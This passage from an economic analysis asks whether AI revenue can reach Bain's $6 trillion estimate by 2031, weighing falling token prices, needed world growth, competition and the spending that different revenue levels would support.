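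Falling prices make revenue harder to predict. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (small pieces of text) in under two years. Customers tend to move to better and more expensive models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly. If it halves every year, customers would have to use 3.2 times as much AI each year as the year before for revenue to grow by 62% a year. After five years, they would be using about 360 times as much. For revenue to reach $6 trillion by then, they would have to use almost 1,800 times as much. Use could grow that fast because cheaper AI makes many new uses worthwhile, but even a large increase in use doesn't guarantee more revenue.

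### One extra point of world growth

David Crawford, chair of Bain's global technology practice, says the infrastructure needs about 1% more world growth a year. 金融界 makes clear that he means one percentage point, such as a rise from 3% to 4%.

Five years of that extra growth would produce enough output to cover the $6 trillion, but only if AI companies received nearly all of it. Workers, other businesses and governments would normally get much of it. If AI companies kept a third, output would have to be $18 trillion higher, and growth would have to rise by about 2.5 percentage points.

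AI revenue can also come from existing budgets instead of growth. If a company replaces $100,000 a year of outside customer support with a $40,000 AI service, the AI industry gains $40,000 of revenue from money the company was already spending. Much of Bain's business row consists of savings like this, and advertising in chatbots would mostly replace other advertising. If $2 trillion of the $6 trillion came from existing budgets and AI companies kept all the extra output, the world would need only about 0.6 points of extra growth.

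The one-point figure therefore illustrates the scale of the task and isn't a real requirement. A one-point rise would be large by historical standards. US productivity growth rose by a little over one point from the mid-1990s, when businesses adopted the internet and cheaper computers. That rise happened in one rich country after decades of investment in computers, whereas Crawford's figure is for the whole world within five years.

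### Why the revenue might come

The potential market is far larger than the market for software. Workers' pay makes up about half of world output, or roughly $60 trillion a year. Bain's estimate for existing products is 2% to 3% of that. If AI can do a tenth of the world's paid work at the same price, or a fifth at half the price, AI revenue could reach $6 trillion a year without any new kind of product.

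AI is also improving faster than most people expected when they made their business plans. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. Companies may take years to reorganize around a system that can do a whole job, so low adoption in 2026 could reflect the weaker models they tried in 2024 and 2025. Sales have been growing while computing was scarce, and some of the late-2026 slowdown could end when new data centers open, at least for companies that have had to limit customers' usage.

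### Why it might not

If several companies can do the same valuable work equally well, competition could push prices down toward the cost of computing, and customers would keep most of the gain. AI could then transform the economy while the companies that paid for the data centers earned a poor return. Anthropic's price cuts are an early sign of this pressure.

Investors so far seem to expect more profit from selling equipment than from selling software. According to 金融界, the market value of hardware and chip companies grew by 24% a year from 2020 to 2026, compared with 6% for software companies. Over six years, those rates bring hardware and chip companies to 3.6 times their starting value and software companies to 1.4 times. But the revenue Bain is looking for has to come from applications.

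The other difficulty is time, because businesses have to test new systems, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, and robots and driverless trucks need factories. Blodget adds that interest rates are rising, which makes waiting more expensive for the smaller cloud companies that borrowed tens of billions of dollars assuming demand would keep growing quickly.

These arguments make $6 trillion in revenue by 2031 unlikely, but they count less against the estimate of $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion from existing products. Reaching that range would take growth of 43% to 76% a year, much slower than in the past year, and wouldn't depend on new inventions.

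### Spending would fall first

If revenue disappoints, companies can spend less than $1.5 trillion in 2031 by ordering fewer chips and delaying new sites, and the revenue they need will fall too. The next table shows how much yearly spending different levels of revenue would support. The second column uses Bain's 25% capex ratio. The third uses the cost-based example, in which customers pay $3 for each dollar of steady spending.

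| AI revenue in 2031 | Spending it supports at Bain's ratio | Spending it supports in the cost-based example |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $300 billion | $400 billion |
| $1.8 trillion | $450 billion | $600 billion |
| $3.3 trillion | $825 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| $6 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2 trillion |

Companies are already spending $700 billion to $950 billion in 2026. Revenue from existing products alone wouldn't support that much by either method, even at the top of Bain's range. If every other revenue source that Bain sizes also reached its full estimate, for a total of $3.3 trillion, companies could keep spending at about the current level or a little above it. A disappointing outcome would therefore probably mean several years of flat or falling investment.

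Cutting spending would limit the losses but not prevent them. If the five hyperscalers' spending grows by 14% a year, they will spend $2.7 trillion from 2026 to 2028. If they decide at the end of 2028 that revenue is too low, they can cancel later projects, but they will still face years of depreciation on the data centers they have already built. Each company also has a reason to wait for its rivals to cut first, because a company that stops building too early could lose its customers if demand recovers.
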